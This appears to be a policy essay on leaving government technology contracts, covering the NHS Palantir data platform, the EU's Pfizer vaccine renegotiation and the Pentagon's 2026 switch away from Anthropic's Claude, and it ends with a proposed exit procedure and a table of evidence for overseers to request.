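The Federated Data Platform links patient and hospital data across the NHS. Palantir won the 2023 competition for the contract with partners including Accenture and PwC. Rivals could bid, but Palantir already had more than three years' experience with the NHS's data, and NHS staff knew its software. According to the award notice, Contracts Finder's *Federated Data Platform and Associated Services* (2025), the first period is worth about £182m and ends on 15 February 2027, when ministers could leave or extend the contract.

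Critics object to the views of Palantir's founders and to the risk of lock-in, and some MPs and doctors dispute that the platform works well. Local Government Lawyer's *Vendor lock-in on public sector data is an "unacceptable point of weakness"* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the House of Commons technology committee urged ministers to leave the contract at the 2027 break. The government answered that the platform works. Ahmed (2026) said in *NHS*, a health minister's written reply to Parliament, that it had beaten every target since it went live in March 2024. An official projection put its benefits at £777m, more than twice the contract's maximum price. Digital Health's *Government considers use of break clause in Palantir NHS contract* (2026) reports that Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's British business, said using the break clause would "harm patient care". That may be true, but it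 also shows how dependent the NHS had become on the platform.

In *NHS* (2025), another minister's reply, Smyth says the contract has a "comprehensive Exit Management Schedule" that obliges Palantir to help with a new competition and a move to another system. But a government review concluded that switching within four months would be too disruptive, according to a Financial Times report cited in Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir's NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026). Ministers had left the decision so late that almost any review would have reached the same conclusion. The government expects the next competition to take 18 months, so it would have had to start by August 2025, a month after Smyth's reply, to have a new supplier by February 2027.

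On 16 November 2026, the health minister James Frith told MPs that Palantir's NHS contract would run until 2029 (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*). Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and said the NHS must avoid over-dependence. Hegarty (2026), writing for the campaign group Foxglove in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, complained that ministers could have ended the contract but chose to continue it.

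The new timetable is also tight. A competition that starts in the second half of 2027 and lasts 18 months will end between January and June 2029. If the two-year extension runs from February 2027, a new supplier would have about six weeks at best to take over a service that the review thought nobody could replace in four months. Unless ministers start the competition sooner or pay for an overlap, they will probably have to extend again. Frith didn't say whether Palantir could bid.

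### The vaccines the EU no longer wanted

By early 2023, demand for Covid vaccine had collapsed, but Pfizer and BioNTech still had hundreds of millions of doses on firm order to deliver under the EU's biggest vaccine contract, signed in May 2021. Some EU contracts allowed cancellation only for late delivery, and Pfizer was delivering. Governments had no right to cancel just because demand had fallen.

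The Commission announced a renegotiated Covid vaccine contract with Pfizer in May 2023. Member states would take fewer doses and spread deliveries over the years to 2026. They could turn the remaining firm orders into options for a fee, which the Commission kept secret. Poland had stopped accepting deliveries in 2022 and refused the new terms. Pfizer sued it in Brussels for about €1.4bn, the price of some 60 million doses. By the end of 2023, Politico had counted at least 215 million Covid vaccine doses thrown away by European countries, worth about €4bn.

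Pfizer's position was reasonable, since it had expanded production to fill firm orders and then filled them. Ordering too much was a forgivable mistake in 2021, when nobody knew which variant would come next and too few doses would have been far worse than too many. But the Commission could have agreed on a cancellation fee that year, while the companies still wanted the order. It had already bought options rather than placing firm orders with Sanofi and GSK.

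An AI provider has a weaker claim to full payment for cancelled capacity because it can rent the chips to someone else. In the earlier example of 1,000 chips reserved at about $26m a year, an agency that no longer needed them with 18 months left would owe about $39m if the contract had no exit clause. If the provider could rent the chips to others at 80% of the original price, it would lose about $8m. The exit fee should be close to that loss, and the contract should state the formula for calculating it.

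### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026 was an unplanned test of how fast a large organisation can switch AI suppliers. The dispute behind it has since divided the courts. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that, before the ban, an official conceded that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because rivals were "just behind" in specialised government uses. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the military was also using Claude in the war with Iran, mainly to sift intelligence reports.

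Hegseth had allowed six months, until 27 August. On 6 March, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, starting with the most critical systems, such as those for nuclear weapons and missile defence. A nearly identical order from Davies on 2 April restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that the Air Force took until 21 May to issue its own order of less than a page.

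Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for critical work where "no viable alternative exists". A unit that wanted an exemption had to submit a plan for limiting the risk.

Contractors had more to do than the short orders suggest. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) reports that they had to certify by the deadline that they had complied fully. The law firm A&O Shearman's advice to contractors, *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* (2026), explains that a standard clause also required many of them to make a reasonable search for the banned products, report any they found within three business days and send a plan for dealing with them within ten. The Air Force's research laboratory wanted a full list by 1 August and removal by 1 September. General Atomics, which makes military drones, passed the order on to its suppliers and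 warned that it might check on them.

The search was hard because companies build on each other's software and may not know that a product uses Claude. Franklin Turner, a contracts lawyer, told Alper that contractors might struggle to show that their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic. The ban's scope was also unclear. Government lawyers accepted in court that one of the two laws the Pentagon had used still let contractors write military software with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but the second law was broader and might forbid it. Fortune (2026) reported that Lockheed Martin expected little disruption because it didn't depend on any single model supplier.

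OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok took over much of the work. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, told reporters that "about 90% has transitioned" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. So the Pentagon had missed its first two deadlines, and about a tenth of the work still had to move after 195 days. Michael also said that users preferred the newer ChatGPT and found Grok much faster. He had reason to sound pleased, because the department was in court with Anthropic at the time. It also isn't clear whether the 90% counted systems, users or tasks. Any declaration that the job was finished would need checking too, because it would rest largely on contractors' own certificates and leave out whatever Davies had exempted.

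Still, the switch was faster than the official's warning in February had suggested, partly because Palantir's Maven, the military's main system for analysing intelligence and choosing targets, stayed in place while the model inside it changed. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* cites a source close to Palantir who said swapping models was simple. Michael said the Maven work had moved months before September. An agency can make its models replaceable this way, but it may then depend on the company whose software holds them, as the NHS does.

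Staff take longer to adjust. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, pointed out that each model makes its own kinds of mistake. After a switch, people keep checking for the old model's errors and miss the new one's. Michael's figures don't cover this adjustment, and a contractor's certificate wouldn't either.

The Pentagon had a firm order from the top, several willing suppliers and a great deal of money. An agency with fewer advantages should allow more than 180 days, or do much of the work beforehand.

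### The exit procedure

The exit terms belong in the first contract, and officials can draft them before any emergency.

The contract should end 90 days after the legal emergency does, or a year after signature, whichever comes first. The one-year limit matters because governments renew emergency powers, as British ministers did with patient data. A second attack might come just before the end date, so the contract should allow one extension, lasting no longer than a new supplier needs to take over. Someone outside the agency should approve the extension in writing.

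Any longer extension needs a new competition first. If the competition takes six months and the handover four, the agency must open bidding two months into a one-year contract. It can hardly do that in the middle of an attack unless officials have already written the tender.

If evaluators add the $60m in switching costs to every rival's bid, the current supplier will nearly always win, and it profits from having made itself hard to leave. If they ignore the $60m, they may choose a bid that costs taxpayers more overall. The best approach is probably to count the switching costs except those the current supplier caused, for example by storing data in a format only its own software can read.

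The agency should export its data every month, starting well before it plans to leave. For a frontier model, this includes the prompts, the instructions for each agent, the test cases, the logs and the corrections that staff made to the model's answers. Many systems search documents through an index of numbers computed by one model, which a different model can't use, so the agency also needs the original documents to build a new index. If the provider has trained a closed model further on the agency's examples, the agency can't take the resulting model with it, but it can keep the examples and train another model on them.

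The agency then runs a week-long trial of the second supplier, longer than the twice-yearly drills. It turns off the main model, moves a real task to the second supplier, and records how long the work takes to return to normal speed. The first supplier stays on call in case of trouble. The agency also mixes known errors into the output to measure the problem Kahn described. If staff catch 18 of 20 mistakes typical of the old model but only 11 of 20 typical of the new one, they need more training before a real switch.

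If the agency holds a copy of the weights, it must delete or return it. An agency can't easily prove that no other copy survives, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. Proving this is much easier if the agency has only ever stored the weights in encrypted form, with the key inside a tamper-resistant device. Destroying the key then makes every encrypted copy useless, and the agency only has to wipe the machines that ran the model. The provider should still keep the version the agency used for the auditors.

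An independent reviewer should publish the costs, the failures and the trial results before anyone decides on a longer extension. Imperial College London is leading an independent evaluation of the NHS platform, but the final report is due in 2029. By then, officials will have written the tender for the platform's replacement and probably judged the bids. An interim report in early 2027 would be more useful, even if less complete.

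An overseer can ask for evidence that would be hard to produce if a step had been only paperwork:

| What the agency says | What the overseer should ask to see |
|---|---|
| The contract has ended | Invoices and login records from after the end date, including those of resellers and contractors |
| We held a competition | How many bidders stayed to the end, when rivals got the data they needed, and how evaluators counted switching costs |
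| We have our data | People who have never worked for the supplier loading the export elsewhere and repeating 50 past tasks |
| We can switch | Timings and missed errors from a trial on a date that the overseer chose |
| We deleted the weights | A list of every machine that held them, and a record of the key's destruction that the provider witnessed |
| We published a review | The date of the review and of the extension decision, and something the agency changed because of it |

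Some use will escape these checks. An American official with access to the Pentagon's portal told Vincent that 20 minutes at home on a personal Claude subscription accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. If any of that work was government business, the ban had moved it to a computer that no auditor can inspect. An overseer should therefore survey staff anonymously about what they use now that the official tool is gone.
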